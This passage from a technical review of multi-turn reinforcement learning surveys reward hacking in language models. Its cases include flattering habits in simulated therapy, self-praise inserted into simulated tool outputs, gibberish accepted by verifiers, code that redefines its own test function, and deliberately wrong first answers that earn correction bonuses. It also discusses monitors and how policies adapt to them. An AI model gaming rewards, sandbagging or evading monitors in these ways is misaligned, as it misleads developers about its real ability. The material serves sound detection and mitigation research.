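Over several turns, the policy picked up habits such as asking two or more questions at once, offering either-or answers, praising ordinary remarks as "perfect", and repeating the patient's story back at length. Most of these would do little harm in a single reply, but they became common. In single-turn training, the share of replies starting with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. By the end, the average reply had more than four of the habits on the researchers' list.

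Their method, Dynalize, builds that list during training. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 samples with their scores and looks for a flaw that the high-scoring ones share. A smaller model then checks every sample for all the flaws on the list, and the reward becomes

$$r = r_{\text{RM}} - 0.5 \times (\text{number of listed flaws found}),$$

where r_RM is the reward model's score. Flaws that stop appearing come off the list. With these penalties, the multi-turn policy's MindEval score stayed high, and in single-turn training the average reply showed fewer than two of the flaws.

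In the multi-turn version, a flaw is penalized by 0.5 once per conversation, even if it appears in all four replies. A flaw that adds 0.3 to the score of each affected reply raises the mean by at most 0.3, which is less than the penalty, so the policy scores best by dropping it completely. But a policy that reduces the flaw from four replies to one still receives the full penalty and loses some of the 0.3. This could make a common habit hard to unlearn gradually. Penalizing each affected reply separately would avoid the problem.

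The reward was again at fault, and retraining the reward model didn't fix it. The original training set had about 30,000 comparisons, and Baldo and colleagues added about 15,000 that marked the discovered habits as worse. The reward model's accuracy on held-out preferences hardly changed (78.5% before, 78.6% after), and a policy trained on it showed the same rise and fall on MindEval. Most of the habits this policy developed were new, but it also asked several questions at once, as before.

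Language models played both the patients and the judges in MindEval, so these scores don't show how real patients would respond. The model that proposed the penalties was also the main judge, which could have favoured Dynalize. Two other judges rated the same single-turn conversations and gave Dynalize at least as large an advantage.

### Self-praise in simulated tool outputs

A language model can also simulate the tools an agent uses. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen team, 2026) describes models that predict what a terminal, search engine or phone would return after an agent's action, so that agents can train on the predictions. During the simulator's own reinforcement learning, a judge model rated each prediction from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including factual accuracy and consistency. The simulator learned to insert praise into the predicted output, such as "operation completed successfully with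 all fields correctly populated", and to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions. This raised the ratings without making the predictions more accurate.

To counter this, the team used programs to check some of the predictions and mark them right or wrong. The judge's rating (scaled to run from 5 to 25) and the program's verdict (0 or 25) count in a ratio of nine to one. If those are weights on the same prediction, praise that raises the average rating by one point (5 after scaling) adds 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 to the reward, while failing the check subtracts 0.1 × 25 = 2.5. The check alone would therefore not stop praise from increasing the total reward for a prediction that fails it, as long as the praise raised the rating by more than about half a point.

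Two other measures probably did much to stop praise from earning reward. The judge had to compare predictable content, such as the exact output of a command, with the real output, so praise in its place earned nothing. The team also removed the policy's reasoning before judging, although this doesn't remove praise inside the prediction. They give no figures for the effect of each measure.

The simulator was trained with a faulty reward, so an agent later trained in it would face a faulty environment. If a simulated tool reports success too readily, the agent could wrongly conclude that its work succeeded, much as the review tool that always reported success made the reward for slides inaccurate.

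### Do rewards for each turn make agents worse?

Developers may reward each turn of a long conversation because a single reward at the end leaves unclear which turns deserve credit. These added rewards can make an agent worse, as Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026) report in *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B for airline customer service, using a simulated customer and a database of bookings. The model solved 58% of test tasks before training, 68% after training with a reward for the final outcome, and 54% after training with additional rewards for each turn.

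Modecrua and colleagues compared the rewards for individual tool calls with the outcomes of 5,952 training conversations. A call earned 1 if it matched the reference solution exactly, 0.3 if it only looked something up, and 0.1 if it made some other change to the database. Look-ups were equally common in successful and failed conversations, so rewarding them did not help identify successful ones. Of the database changes that matched no reference action, 98.5% occurred in failed conversations, yet each earned 0.1.

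They also blame misplaced credit. Each turn's advantage included its own reward, the rewards of later turns, and the outcome of the whole conversation. In a failed conversation, the outcome contributed about −0.87, which outweighed the +0.05 that a look-up earned, so training discouraged necessary look-ups whenever the agent failed later. But the outcome reinforced look-ups in successful conversations, and look-ups were equally common in successful and failed conversations, so the two effects should largely have cancelled.

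Their remedy sets each type of reward according to how strongly it correlates with success. Look-ups now earn 0 and unmatched changes earn −0.1. The advantage formula also gives later rewards less weight and reduces the separate outcome term to 30%. With these changes, the model solved 69.5% of the test tasks, 15.5 points more than with the original per-turn rewards but only 1.5 points more than with no per-turn rewards, a difference of three conversations out of 200.

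The 14-point loss is weak evidence against per-turn rewards in general. Modecrua and colleagues attribute about 70% of it to a lower learning rate in the run with per-turn rewards, which leaves about 4 points for other causes. That run was also longer, at 187 steps compared with 60 for the run with the outcome reward. Length may matter, because with outcome rewards alone, a smaller model declined sharply after step 70, and the larger model, trained with ordinary GRPO, scored 54% after 480 steps.

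Per-turn rewards have helped elsewhere. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared different reward frequencies for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in TextWorld, a set of text-based games. The figures are success rates under two training algorithms.

| Average steps per reward | PPO | RLOO |
|---|---|---|
| 10.2 (completion only) | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| 2.9 | 0.29 | 0.55 |
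| 1.2 | 0.58 | 0.55 |

More frequent rewards helped in three of four comparisons. TextWorld gives intermediate rewards for real steps towards the goal, whereas the airline agent received a reward of 0.3 for looking up anything.

### Tool calls with negative total credit

Rewarding only the final answer avoids badly chosen rewards for individual turns, but it can still penalise useful tool calls. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) studies models that run code to solve mathematics problems. When Qwen2.5-3B was trained with a multi-turn form of GRPO, its accuracy rose at first and then fell below that of a reference model without tools. The trained model kept calling tools about as often, but fewer of its calls ran successfully.

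The paper's explanation starts from the fact that every token in a failed trajectory gets the same negative advantage, including calls that worked. In this version of GRPO, each trajectory counts once per turn in the mean and standard deviation, so positive and negative advantages balance over turns. They need not balance over the tokens that make up tool calls. If all rewards are 0 or 1, the total credit for those tokens is

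$$C_{\text{tool}} = \frac{M\sigma}{N}\,\big(\bar m^{+} - \bar m^{-}\big),$$

where M is the number of turns in the group, N the number of tokens and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. The terms m̄⁺ and m̄⁻ are the average numbers of tool-call tokens per turn in right and wrong trajectories.

Suppose that three of four trajectories reach the right answer in two turns, with one tool call each, and the fourth fails after six turns and five calls. The successful trajectories then have six turns in total and the failed one also has six, so the advantages are +1 and −1. If each call is 50 tokens long, the calls in the successful trajectories contribute +150 and those in the failed one contribute −250. Tool calls therefore get negative credit overall, although most trajectories succeeded.

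Failed trajectories tend to contain more tool calls because models retry after an error. They are also longer, so averaging the update over tokens gives them more weight. In 73.6% of the batches measured, this weighting turned the total credit for tool calls from positive to negative.

However, a negative total doesn't prove that training discourages tool use. Many of the extra calls are retries after an error, and giving up at that point would probably have led to a wrong answer and a negative advantage too. Finding out what training favours would require comparing a retry with other actions from the same point. The steady rate of tool use in the Qwen run is another reason to doubt that training discourages it. But a smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, gradually used tools less under ReTool, another training method, while its training accuracy rose.

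The proposed remedy, TACA (Transition-Aware Credit Assignment), has three parts. First, if the average advantage of a question's tool-call tokens is negative, TACA raises each token's advantage by the same amount to bring the average to zero. In the example above, it would add 0.25, so that successful calls get +1.25 and the others −0.75. This correction alone would protect tool use even on questions where it makes results worse, so TACA also compares the average rewards of trajectories with and without tools, and shifts the decision to call a tool towards whichever did better. Finally, it trains the model to reproduce tool calls from earlier correct trajectories.

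| Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks | Multi-turn GRPO | TACA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28.6 | 33.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39.9 | 43.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.6 | 46.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13.6 | 15.2 |

On the smallest Qwen model, removing any one part of TACA lowered its score by about 3 points. Without the correction for negative credit, TACA still beat GRPO by 1.6 points, so the correction explains only some of the gain. Practising old calls may help simply by keeping the model's calls well formed. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (Hao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that alternating reinforcement learning with supervised training made tool use more stable in models whose call format had collapsed but whose underlying ability remained.

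The final-answer reward was sound here, but training divided the credit badly. A model that answers without tools is not reward hacking if it does just as well, but it is a problem if the model stops making tool calls that would have led to more correct answers.

### When the test results are wrong

Feedback from tools can be false. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Online and Offline RL*, trained models to write a program, see the result of a failed test, and revise. Their method, Cobalt, collects such exchanges from a reference model and cuts them off at different turns. The model in training then writes only the next program, so credit doesn't have to be divided among turns. Its reward depends mainly on how many hidden tests that program passes. Cobalt raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on LiveCodeBench from 32.3% to 38.5% after several revisions.

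Chen and colleagues tested how much the models relied on the feedback by swapping the expected outputs of two visible tests in each of 184 problems. No correct program can pass a swapped test. All six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, became less accurate after seeing the results of these tests. Some added special cases for the false test, while others changed the program's logic or reinterpreted the problem.

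The researchers counted a revision as hacking if it newly passed the false test the model had just been shown and also passed all the correct visible tests.

| Model | Before training | After fine-tuning and Cobalt | With false tests in Cobalt's training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 8B | 61 | 196 | 119 |
| Qwen3-8B | 229 | 855 | 85 |

These counts partly reflect ability, since a weak model often fails the correct tests, so its revisions don't meet the definition of hacking. A model that keeps switching between two versions of a program also adds to the count each time. GPT-5 had more hacking revisions than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (879 against 698), but they came from fewer problems (30 against 57), and its final accuracy was higher.

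On the problems with swapped tests, the trained Qwen model's accuracy fell from 47.0% on its first program to 41.4% after eight revisions. When training included about 6,900 examples with false test results, accuracy instead rose from 47.7% to 50.5%. The reward still came from correct hidden tests, so the model could earn it only by ignoring the false results. Adding these examples slightly lowered Qwen's accuracy on LiveCodeBench, where the feedback is reliable.

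Chen and colleagues call the behaviour in-context reward hacking, but it differs from the slide agent's loop because Cobalt's reward favoured correct programs throughout. Following a false test would have lowered the reward. The fault was in the environment, where the visible tests had always been right during ordinary training, so the model was not rewarded for recognising false ones. Qwen still made 85 hacking revisions after training on false results, and 64 of them solved a different problem from the one it was given.

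## Which measurements show that one aim is being traded for another?

Suppose that two training runs each produce a model that answers 100 questions, reviews its answers, and ends with 65 right.

| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Right to right | 60 | 5 |
| Wrong to right | 5 | 60 |
| Right to wrong | 5 | 0 |
| Wrong to wrong | 30 | 35 |
| First-answer accuracy | 65% | 5% |
| Final-answer accuracy | 65% | 65% |

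Both runs have the same final-answer accuracy, but run B's model is wrong 95% of the time when asked for a single answer. The usual measure of self-correction, the gain in accuracy from first to final answer, makes run B look better, at 60 points compared with 0 for run A. Run B's model also corrects 63% of its wrong first answers, compared with 14% in run A, and never changes a right one to a wrong one. The training reward can favour run B as well. If a right final answer earns 1 and a correction earns another 0.5, the average reward is 0.675 in run A and 0.95 in run B.

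First-answer accuracy shows the difference but not its cause. Run B's model may have learned to answer wrongly at first, or it may have started at 5% and learned only to review. To tell which, developers need the model's first-answer accuracy before training, and preferably that of a control run without the bonus. A more direct check is to look at questions the starting model reliably answered correctly. If run B's model now gets those wrong and then fixes them, lack of ability probably doesn't explain the wrong first answers.

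| Measurement | Failure it can reveal | Failure it misses |
|---|---|---|
| First-answer accuracy | First answers sacrificed for corrections | Reviews that do harm |
| Final-answer accuracy | Loss of ability overall | A trade between the two answers |
| Transition counts | Spoiled answers offset by an equal number of fixes | The reason why first answers are wrong |
| How often the answer changes | Copying, or changing almost everything | Changes that don't help |
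| Edit distance between attempts | Near-copies presented as revisions | A full rewrite that keeps the same mistake |
| Each reward component, logged separately | One aim falling while another rises | A fault in how a component scores its aim |
| Held-out accuracy beside training reward | Reward gains without progress on the task | Losses on aims outside the test |

### Reviews that cancel out

Transition counts matter even for models that haven't been trained to review their answers. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, asked five recent models to criticise and revise their own answers without such training. On multiple-choice questions from BBEH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell only from 35.0% to 34.5%, because the review corrected 12.75% of all the answers and spoiled 13.25%.

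A large gain from reviewing doesn't prove that a model planted errors either. Mistral Large, again without special training, rose from 34.6% to 65.0% on logic puzzles that ask for true-or-false values satisfying a list of conditions. Checking a proposed solution to such a puzzle is much easier than finding one, so a model that plants no errors can still score low at first and high after review.

Kumar and colleagues also tracked how often the second answer differed from the first, which revealed that the model was copying its first answer in ordinary multi-turn training. Tang and colleagues saw an extreme case in a variant of their chart experiment that used half the samples to train single answers. The model repeated its first program in 63% of cases, and its revisions improved the score by only 0.05% on average.

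A very high rate of changed answers is also a warning. In Codenames, a word-association game, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue on about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. Stav and colleagues suggest treating such a rate as a sign that the prompt or the task needs adjusting. The rate means little without the transition counts, however, because a model that is nearly always right should rarely change its answer. The rate can also include changes from one wrong answer to another, which the transition counts leave out. Run A's model changed at least 10 answers, but the total could be as high as 40 if it replaced every remaining wrong answer with a different wrong one.

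Kumar and colleagues measured the edit distance between two responses, which is the number of small changes needed to turn one into the other, and divided it by their combined length. The untrained model sometimes rewrote much of its response, while the models fine-tuned on corrections often changed nothing. For Pair-SFT, the ratios also differed between training problems and new ones, which suggests that what it learned about revising did not fully carry over. But a small edit can be enough to correct a response. In the remainder problem at the start of this report, the key step was replacing an 8 with a 1.

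### Giving both models the same mistakes

Run B's repair rate of 63% could reflect skill at reviewing or first answers whose mistakes were easy to fix. Developers can separate the two by giving different models the same mistakes to fix. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) does this for tool use, with 191 histories that contained a failed tool call, 100 from the untrained model and 91 from the trained one. Both models chose the next action in each history. The trained model corrected the error 41.4% of the time and the untrained model 27.2%. Since both faced the same errors, the trained model must have become better at correcting them.

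This test needs to be paired with a second test that uses the model's own mistakes, because skill on a fixed set may not carry over to them, as it did not with Pair-SFT.

Testing a model without feedback can also reveal a trade-off. Liu, Song and colleagues found lower success at independent attempts after multi-turn training, which testing only with feedback would have missed.

### Separate rewards and the right held-out test

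If run B's developers logged correctness and the correction bonus separately, they would see the same 0.65 for correctness as in run A, but a bonus of 0.30 instead of 0.025. The total reward alone would look like progress. Verma's search agent, whose run collapsed at step 1302, shows why developers should also plot accuracy on held-out questions alongside these curves.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built an environment in which the faulty component of the reward is known. They trained Qwen3-4B on instruction following and health questions, using a language model as the judge. A second judge added 0.5 to the reward whenever a response had a chosen feature, such as self-praise. The model learned to exploit this bonus in six of eight settings. In those settings, the total reward typically rose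 while the first judge's score stalled or fell.

They date the start of hacking to the first step at which two smoothed measures both pass set thresholds. One is the gap between the total reward and the first judge's score, and the other is the share of high-scoring responses that have the feature. The dates range from step 68 to step 478. Features that tended to occur in good responses early in training became exploits sooner, perhaps because training reinforced them along with the good work. But the gap is 0.5 times the share of all responses with the feature, so both measures track how common the feature is. The date therefore marks when the feature spread, and only the first judge's score can show when quality began to fall.

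The choice of held-out test also matters, as the models trained on instruction following demonstrate.

| Training | Instruction-following test | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 10.3 |
| Without a bonus | 33.3 | 8.5 |
| With a bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 10.5 |

The model that learned to praise itself became much worse at following instructions, but it had the highest score of the three on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark on which a language model compares responses. The researchers suspect that this judge gives high scores to some of the same habits. A useful held-out test has to measure the aim that the model might be sacrificing, with a grader that doesn't share the reward's fault.

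### A model that passes every check by never changing its mind

The Self-Disagreement method rewards correct final answers after a challenge, so *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* includes three checks for hacking. In the first, Abbasloo and Cheng compared first-answer accuracy after the same amount of training in each version and found that it didn't fall. They treat this only as a control, because training raised first-answer accuracy in every version, including one that ran the challenge but rewarded only the first answer.

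The second check measured how often the final answer reproduced the challenger's. The rate was 0.693 in the version that rewarded only first answers, and between 0.393 and 0.419 in the versions that rewarded a correct ruling on the challenge. Removing the ruling raised it to 0.705. The models that defended their answers better copied the challenger less often, so more copying could not explain their gains. The third check looked for unreadable answers, which were too rare for malformed output to be a source of reward for Self-Disagreement.

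A model that ignored every challenge would pass all three checks, because its first answers would be unaffected, its copying rate would be low and its format would be fine. The paper acknowledges that its checks miss this stubbornness, so it penalises and measures stubbornness separately.

One of its measures is an odds ratio. It divides the odds that a model stays right when a wrong answer challenges it by the odds that it stays wrong when a right answer challenges it. Facing challenges to its own first answers, the untrained Qwen3-8B stayed right 53.3% of the time and stayed wrong 15.9% of the time, while the trained model did so 88.9% and 46.7% of the time:

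$$\frac{0.533/0.467}{0.159/0.841} \approx 6.0, \qquad \frac{0.889/0.111}{0.467/0.533} \approx 9.1.$$

A model unaffected by the challenge would keep its answer equally often whether the challenge was right or wrong, and would score exactly 1. By this measure too, training made the model better at distinguishing right challenges from wrong ones.

Abbasloo and Cheng also split the gain in accuracy under challenge into two parts. One comes from meeting easier situations, for example because more first answers are right. The other, which they call skill, comes from handling the same situations better. If π is the share of cases in a situation and r is the share of those that end with the right answer, the change is

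$$\Delta\,\text{accuracy} = \sum_m \Delta\pi_m\, r_m^{\text{base}} + \sum_m \pi_m^{\text{trained}}\,\Delta r_m.$$

The second sum, skill, accounts for 11.1 of Qwen3-8B's 12.3 points. This figure is weaker evidence against stubbornness than the odds ratio, because the test contains more than twice as many wrong challenges to right answers as right challenges to wrong ones, so holding firm is usually correct. A model that started with the untrained Qwen's first answers and ignored every challenge would gain about 4.7 points of "skill".

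### When the verifier is wrong

Accuracy can be misleading when the same checker measures it and supplies the training reward. Rentschler and Roberts avoided this problem by measuring accuracy against the true answers, which their main reward never used. Developers need a separate check even when the verifier has the reference answer, as Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found for mathematics in *From Accuracy to Robustness*.

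They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO. A program compared each answer with the reference, and a language model then rechecked the answers the program rejected. At each checkpoint, they sampled responses to 1,000 training questions and had GPT-4o judge them as an "oracle", a more trustworthy grader that was not used in the reward. GPT-4o's judgements agreed closely with those of human annotators on a separate set of 1,000 examples.

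With one verifier, the training reward and the oracle's reward diverged at around iteration 450, when the training reward surged. The oracle's reward later fell steeply. The policy had learned to submit a single symbol such as "{", or long stretches of gibberish, which the verifier accepted. Huang and colleagues had fine-tuned this verifier to be more accurate. On a fixed set of hard cases, fine-tuning raised the share of correct answers it accepted from 49% to 62%, and the share of accepted answers that were correct from 68% to 73%. The version without fine-tuning was less accurate on those cases, but its reward stayed close to the oracle's during training.

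A verifier that gave its verdict without first writing out its reasoning did better, and the gap between its reward and the oracle's stayed below 0.004 throughout training. Attacking a verifier can also expose faults that have not yet appeared in training. The verifier without fine-tuning accepted empty symbols in 23.6% of attacks, even though the policy never learned to exploit this. A matching reward curve therefore shows that the current policy isn't exploiting the verifier, but a stronger policy still might.

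Verifiers can also reject correct answers. On average, the rule-based checkers rejected 14% of correct answers, often because the answer was in an unfamiliar form, and they rejected a larger share when stronger models wrote the answers. Training reward can then lag behind real progress. An oracle reveals both kinds of error, provided it doesn't make the same mistakes as the verifier.

### When reward rises and correctness falls

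Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when a faulty verifier makes training do harm. Let p be the share of responses that the verifier accepts and q the share of accepted responses that are wrong. They assume that the verifier accepts every right answer, so the share of right answers is p(1 − q), which changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,p(1-q) = (1-q)\,\dot p - p\,\dot q,$$

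where a dot means the rate of change. Reward is p, so reward rises while correctness falls when

$$\dot p > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad p\,\dot q > (1-q)\,\dot p.$$

Correctness falls as acceptances rise if the loss from a larger share of accepted answers being wrong exceeds the gain from accepting more answers. Suppose acceptance rises from 60% to 80%, while the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 10% to 40%. Reward rises by 20 points, but correctness falls from 54% to 48%.

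Wrong answers that the verifier accepts can also become more common during training, because the more often they appear, the more they contribute to each update. Learning to favour right answers over rejected ones can counteract this, or add to it if the same changes favour the accepted errors even more than the right answers. In a small simulation, when 10% of accepted answers were wrong at the start of training, both reward and correctness rose. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

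More detailed logs of the same training run can't show whether one aim is being traded for another. Suppose two worlds have the same verifier, but only in one of them is every accepted answer right. The verifier gives the same rewards in both, so training produces the same responses, updates and statistics, including measures such as the entropy of the model's output. Moya and colleagues prove that no monitor restricted to this record can distinguish the two worlds. This is a worst-case result. A person who reads the log and sees gibberish will know that something is wrong, but only by using knowledge of what a right answer looks like, which the verifier's record doesn't contain.

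### Auditing some of the accepted answers

An audit establishes whether accepted answers are actually right. A modest sample can be enough to detect errors. If 10% of accepted answers are wrong, a random sample of 30 has about a 96% chance of including at least one wrong answer.

Moya and colleagues also use audits to correct the training. Their method works out which change to the model would make the audited errors less likely, then removes the part of that change that would speed up or slow down the growth in reward. What remains moves probability from accepted errors to right answers:

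$$u = -\lambda\,P_\perp \nabla p_{\text{audited errors}}.$$

Here u is the correction added to the ordinary update, λ is its strength, and P⊥ removes the part that lies along the reward's gradient. The correction must be strong enough to outweigh the push towards errors from the verifier.

They tested this with Qwen2-0.5B on a task where it had to replace every digit in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with the right ending but a wrong beginning, so copying the hint earned the full reward. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model on a mixture of right answers, copied hints and answers that the verifier would reject.

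| Training | Accepted by the verifier | Actually right |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| With audits of every accepted answer | | 97.2% |
| With audits of a quarter of accepted answers | | 95.2% |

Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers worked almost as well as auditing all of them. But this task has one obvious exploit, so a correction learned from some copied hints should apply to the rest. When a model has many different exploits, a small set of audits may miss some. The theoretical guarantee also assumes that audits cover every accepted error. Audits cost more when an expert has to determine the correct answer.

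### Monitors that label hacking during training

A cheaper option is to have an automatic monitor label every response. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) tested this on Qwen3-4B, with ten training runs per set-up. In the main task, which was programming, a correct program earned a reward of 3 and code that compiled earned 0.5. The model could also pass without solving the problem by defining its own version of the function that ran the tests. Without a monitor, the model learned to do this in all ten runs.

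The researchers used two kinds of realistic monitor: a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, and a larger language model acting as a judge. For comparison, they simulated monitors with 90%, 70% or 50% accuracy by randomly flipping the true labels. The basic set-up subtracted 3 from a response's reward when a realistic monitor flagged it. Most runs still ended in hacking, and the simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy did at least as well as realistic ones of equal or higher accuracy. Policies can adapt to a monitor, so its accuracy on a fixed set of examples, such as the detection benchmark *RH-Detect* (2026), is a poor guide to how well it will work in training.

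Accuracy still affects the incentive. With a random-error monitor that is right 90% of the time, a hack earns 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 on average. An honest attempt that succeeds 35% of the time earns 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25. At 70% accuracy, the same calculation gives 1.4 for hacking and 0.65 for honesty. If a is the monitor's accuracy and w is the penalty as a multiple of the reward for a correct program, honesty pays when

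$$w\,(2a - 1) > 0.65.$$

A 70% monitor would therefore need a penalty more than 1.6 times as large as the reward for a correct program. Higher success rates lower the required penalty, which may be one reason easier problems helped. Only 60% of unmonitored runs learned the hack on an easier set of problems, and it appeared about 70 steps later on average.

However, when Wong and colleagues doubled the penalty and made it proportional to the monitor's score, 40% of runs ended up giving almost only wrong answers. These runs would count as successes if only hacking were measured, so the researchers grouped them with the failures.

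Developers can instead screen out flagged responses so that they don't contribute to the update. In *Steering RL Training* (2025), an earlier benchmark with three runs per set-up, the same researchers found that penalties prevented hacking more reliably than screening. Hacking exceeded 20% in one run with penalties and in four with screening. Screening did less damage to programming ability, with scores 2.3 points higher at equal monitor strength. This is probably because a mistaken penalty discourages good code, while mistaken screening only wastes it. Too much screening can also backfire. In one run, the monitor removed more than half of the responses, and the hacks it missed came to dominate the updates.

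With perfect labels, both methods prevented nearly all hacking, and the models programmed better than one trained without the loophole. The loss of ability in other runs therefore came from the monitors' mistakes. The later study recommends screening with probes but found no benefit from it with judges. It also recommends flagging responses at a low threshold, even if this causes more false alarms, and using more capable judges. All the judges were similarly accurate before training, but the model solved 19.4% of test problems after training with the stronger GLM 5.1 and 12.7% with Qwen3 235B.

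Wong and colleagues then applied these lessons to two other tasks. In one, the model answered medical questions and got half credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion. A better judge setup cut this agreement by 23.2 points, to the level of a model trained without that incentive, with no loss of accuracy. In the other, the model wrote biographies and could earn more reward by inventing details. The improved judge reduced hacking by 86.2 points, while the improved probe reduced it by only 9 points.

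All three tasks involve a single response, which the monitor can check for the exploit. A deliberately wrong first answer, however, may look exactly like an honest mistake. Detecting it also requires evidence of whether the model could have answered correctly, which the starting model's accuracy on the same question provides.

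## Which signals inside training warn of collapse?

Training software already computes reward variance, KL divergence from the reference model, entropy and the gradient norm. Unlike audits and monitors, these measurements don't require a person or another model to judge the outputs. Entropy measures the model's uncertainty about each next token, and is zero when the model gives one token all the probability. The gradient norm is the size of the gradient computed from a batch, which the optimizer uses to update the parameters.

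Each number can change for good or bad reasons.

| Change | Harmless cause | Worrying cause |
|---|---|---|
| Reward variance falls | The model now answers reliably | Every attempt fails, or repeats the same exploit |
| Entropy falls | The model is rightly more confident | The model repeats stock phrases |
| Entropy rises | The model is trying new approaches | The output is turning into noise |
| Gradient norm spikes | A rare success on a hard question | Updates large enough to damage the model |
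| KL divergence rises | The model has learned something new | The model has lost its output format |

### The Echo Trap

In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for changes in these numbers that come before a run fails. They trained a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters on three games and a larger one on the simulated shop WebShop. In Bandit, the model chooses once between two slot-machine arms. In Sokoban, it pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them out of a corner. In Frozen Lake, it crosses a slippery grid where only a third of its moves go in the intended direction.

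Success in Bandit and Sokoban rose and then collapsed with both GRPO and PPO, an older algorithm that trains a second network to estimate future reward. PPO lasted longer in those two games and GRPO lasted longer in Frozen Lake, while WebShop training didn't collapse. In the pattern the researchers call the Echo Trap, rewards become uniform, entropy drops, gradients spike, and the model keeps repeating phrases that once earned reward. Before training, the model's reasoning in Bandit discussed what the arms' names, Dragon and Phoenix, might symbolise. By step 150, it wrote variations on "My initial intention is to pick arm Dragon" and gave no reason.

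| PPO run | Reward variance | Average reward | Gradient spikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | drops at step 40 | collapses at step 90 | step 90 |
| Bandit | lowest around step 70 | peaks at step 120 | step 170 |
| Sokoban | collapses near step 10 | collapses near step 10 | step 110 |

Reward variance gave 50 steps of warning in Frozen Lake and none in Sokoban. In Bandit, it was lowest 50 steps before the reward peaked, so a developer who stopped the run then would have missed the remaining improvement. The gradient spikes came when the reward fell or later, so they are better evidence that a run cannot recover than that it is about to collapse.

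Bandit also shows why reward variance is hard to interpret. Phoenix always gives a reward of 0.15, while Dragon gives 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. A model that always picks Dragon behaves as uniformly as one that always picks Phoenix, but its rewards have a standard deviation of 0.43 instead of 0 because Dragon's reward depends on chance. The low point at step 70 may mean only that the model preferred Phoenix at the time.

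Dragon is the better choice on average, so the repetitive outputs at step 150 were correct. Losing the reasoning could still matter when the task changes. In a version of Bandit with the names' usual associations reversed, a model trained to reason first succeeded 67.6% of the time, compared with 56.3% for one trained to answer directly.

Entropy is also hard to interpret. A drop in entropy is part of the Echo Trap, but entropy also declined steadily in the healthy GRPO run on Frozen Lake. In the GRPO runs that failed on Bandit and Sokoban, it rose quickly or moved erratically.

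The stabilised method, StarPO-S, trains only on the prompts with the highest reward variance, by default the top quarter. It also removes the KL penalty and raises PPO's upper clipping limit, so that an update stops pushing up a token's probability after it has grown by 28% instead of the usual 20%. In Frozen Lake with PPO, keeping three-quarters of the prompts delayed the collapse from step 100 to step 140, and keeping half prevented it. Filtering helped less with GRPO. StarPO-S still solved only 20.3% of Sokoban puzzles, while the same model reached 74.6% after fine-tuning on worked solutions.

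Other researchers use the name "Echo Trap" for different failures. Du and colleagues use it for a model that repeats its answer from one review to the next, and *EvoTrainer* (2026) uses it for overlong, repetitive trajectories. During one run with a software-engineering agent, the validation score rose from 29.7 to 33.3 while the average number of turns doubled to 76 and the number of degenerate trajectories grew from 23 to 194, so trajectory length is worth recording as well. *Qwen-AgentWorld* relates RAGEN's pattern to a collapse in its own simulator, which happened quickly when several training samples came from the same trajectory and shared a long opening. Sampling only one turn from each trajectory solved the problem.

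### Varied reasoning that ignores the question

Entropy can miss a failure completely. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, describe "template collapse", in which a model's reasoning still varies between attempts but no longer depends on the question. If X is the question and Z is the reasoning, then

$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z \mid X).$$

H(Z) measures how much the reasoning varies across all questions, and H(Z | X) measures how much it varies among attempts at the same question. The mutual information, I(X;Z), measures how much one can infer about the question from the reasoning. The entropy that developers usually monitor corresponds to H(Z | X).

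Suppose there are two equally common questions and four reasoning templates, A to D. For each question, the model picks at random from the templates listed below. The last three columns are in bits.

| State | Question 1 | Question 2 | H(Z) | H(Z \| X) | I(X;Z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | A, B | C, D | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Template collapse, two templates | A, B | A, B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Template collapse, four templates | A, B, C, D | A, B, C, D | 2 | 2 | 0 |
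| Confident but responsive | A | C | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Complete collapse | A | A | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a healthy model collapses to two templates, the monitored entropy stays at 1 bit. If it uses all four templates for both questions, entropy doubles, which could look like healthy exploration. If it uses only A for one question and only C for the other, entropy falls to zero, even though its reasoning still depends fully on the question.

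### Matching reasoning to its question

Exact mutual information is impractical to compute for long texts, so Wang, Gui and colleagues estimate it with a matching test. A training batch contains several questions and several reasoning traces for each. For every trace, they compute the probability that the model would have written it after each question in the batch. A match is correct if the trace is most probable after its own question. If the reasoning doesn't depend on the questions, the success rate falls to chance, which is 1.56% with 64 questions. Their main training runs used eight questions per batch, so chance was 12.5%.

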